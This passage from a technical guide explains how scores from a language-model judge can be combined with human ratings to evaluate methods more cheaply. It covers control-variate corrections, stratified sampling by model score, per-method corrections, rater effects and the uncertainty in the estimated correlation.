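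Scoring more features with the model soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.84, even an unlimited number would raise the equivalent human sample only from 124 features to 136. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) finds the same limit when ranking language models. Its simulations kept 1,000 human comparisons and raised the number of model comparisons from 1,000 to 16,000. The model judges' share of the variance fell substantially, and the human sample increasingly limited precision. The paper also finds that treating human and model answers as if they came from the same process produces persistent bias and intervals that miss the true value too often. A team should therefore not simply add the language model to its mixed-effects model as another rater.

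### How much human work this saves

The gain is smaller if the team already spreads its human trials over many features. The next table compares three ways of using 600 human trials per method in the illustrative study. It assumes that the correlation of 0.84 applies to human scores from 15 trials per feature, and that raters have no leanings. The last two columns give the minimum detectable difference in points.

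| Human-rated features per method | Trials per feature | People alone | With 1,000 model-scored features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 17.0 | 9.6 |
| 120 | 5 | 11.2 | 8.1 |
| 600 | 1 | 7.7 | 7.4 |

Model scores help a lot when people rate only 40 features, but having them rate 600 features with one trial each is better, even without a model. The scores can show whether the team's features are easier than average, but they can't predict whether a particular rater will make a lucky guess. With one trial per feature, most of the remaining variance comes from this kind of noise.

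This also helps explain a disappointing result from text-generation research. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used control variates to combine automatic scores with human judgements of summaries and answers to questions. They proved that no unbiased estimator could cost less than theirs, but it reduced costs by only 7% to 13%. They name the quality of the automatic metric and the prompt shown to human evaluators as the two bottlenecks. Today's models agree with people better than the metrics of 2018 did, but noisy human answers still limit the savings.

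Model scores are most useful when each human-rated feature is expensive. If preparing a feature costs ten times as much as a trial, adding model scores raises the best number of trials per feature from about 5 to about 12, because the scores already account for much of the variation between features.

A simpler way to use the scores is to help choose which features people rate. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting this way and adding further correction only if it improves the result once the full cost of the evaluation is counted. For example, a team could sort the 1,000 features of each method into five equal groups by model score and draw eight at random from each. The sample then has the same mix of low- and high-scoring features as the full set, and its plain average needs no correction. If model and human scores have a correlation of 0.84, these 40 features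 give about the same precision as 100 chosen by simple random sampling.

### When the correction is valid

The features that people rate must be chosen at random, either from the full set or from groups of known size. Suppose people rate only features that look promising, with model scores averaging one standard deviation above the mean. Some of those features scored high by luck, so people will tend to rate them less favourably than the model did. With a correlation of 0.84, the plain correction would make the method's mean about 4 points too low. The model must also score these features the same way as the rest, with the same version, prompt and settings.

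Each method needs its own correction. If the judge scores A 6 points too high and B correctly, a single correction pooled across both methods subtracts 3 points from each, and A's advantage is still 6 points too large. In the worked example, people therefore have to rate 40 features from A and another 40 from B.

The human raters' leanings also remain, because the correction moves the model's mean towards the average of the people in the study. If ten raters share the trials and $\sigma_{RM}$ is 0.05, the minimum detectable difference with 40 human-rated features per method rises from 9.6 to 11.5 points. To include raters in the analysis, the team can replace each human score $h$ with $h - \lambda m$, where $m$ is the model's score for the same feature, and compare the methods within groups of raters as before. The team then adds $\lambda$ times the difference between the model's two overall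 means to the estimated difference.

Finally, the team has to estimate the correlation from its own human-rated features, separately for each method. A correlation across both methods can be high just because people and the model rate the same method higher. The value of 0.84 comes from only 56 features, and its 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 0.90. Over this range, 40 human-rated features give the same precision as 85 to about 180 would without the model's ratings, so a cautious team should count on no more than 85.
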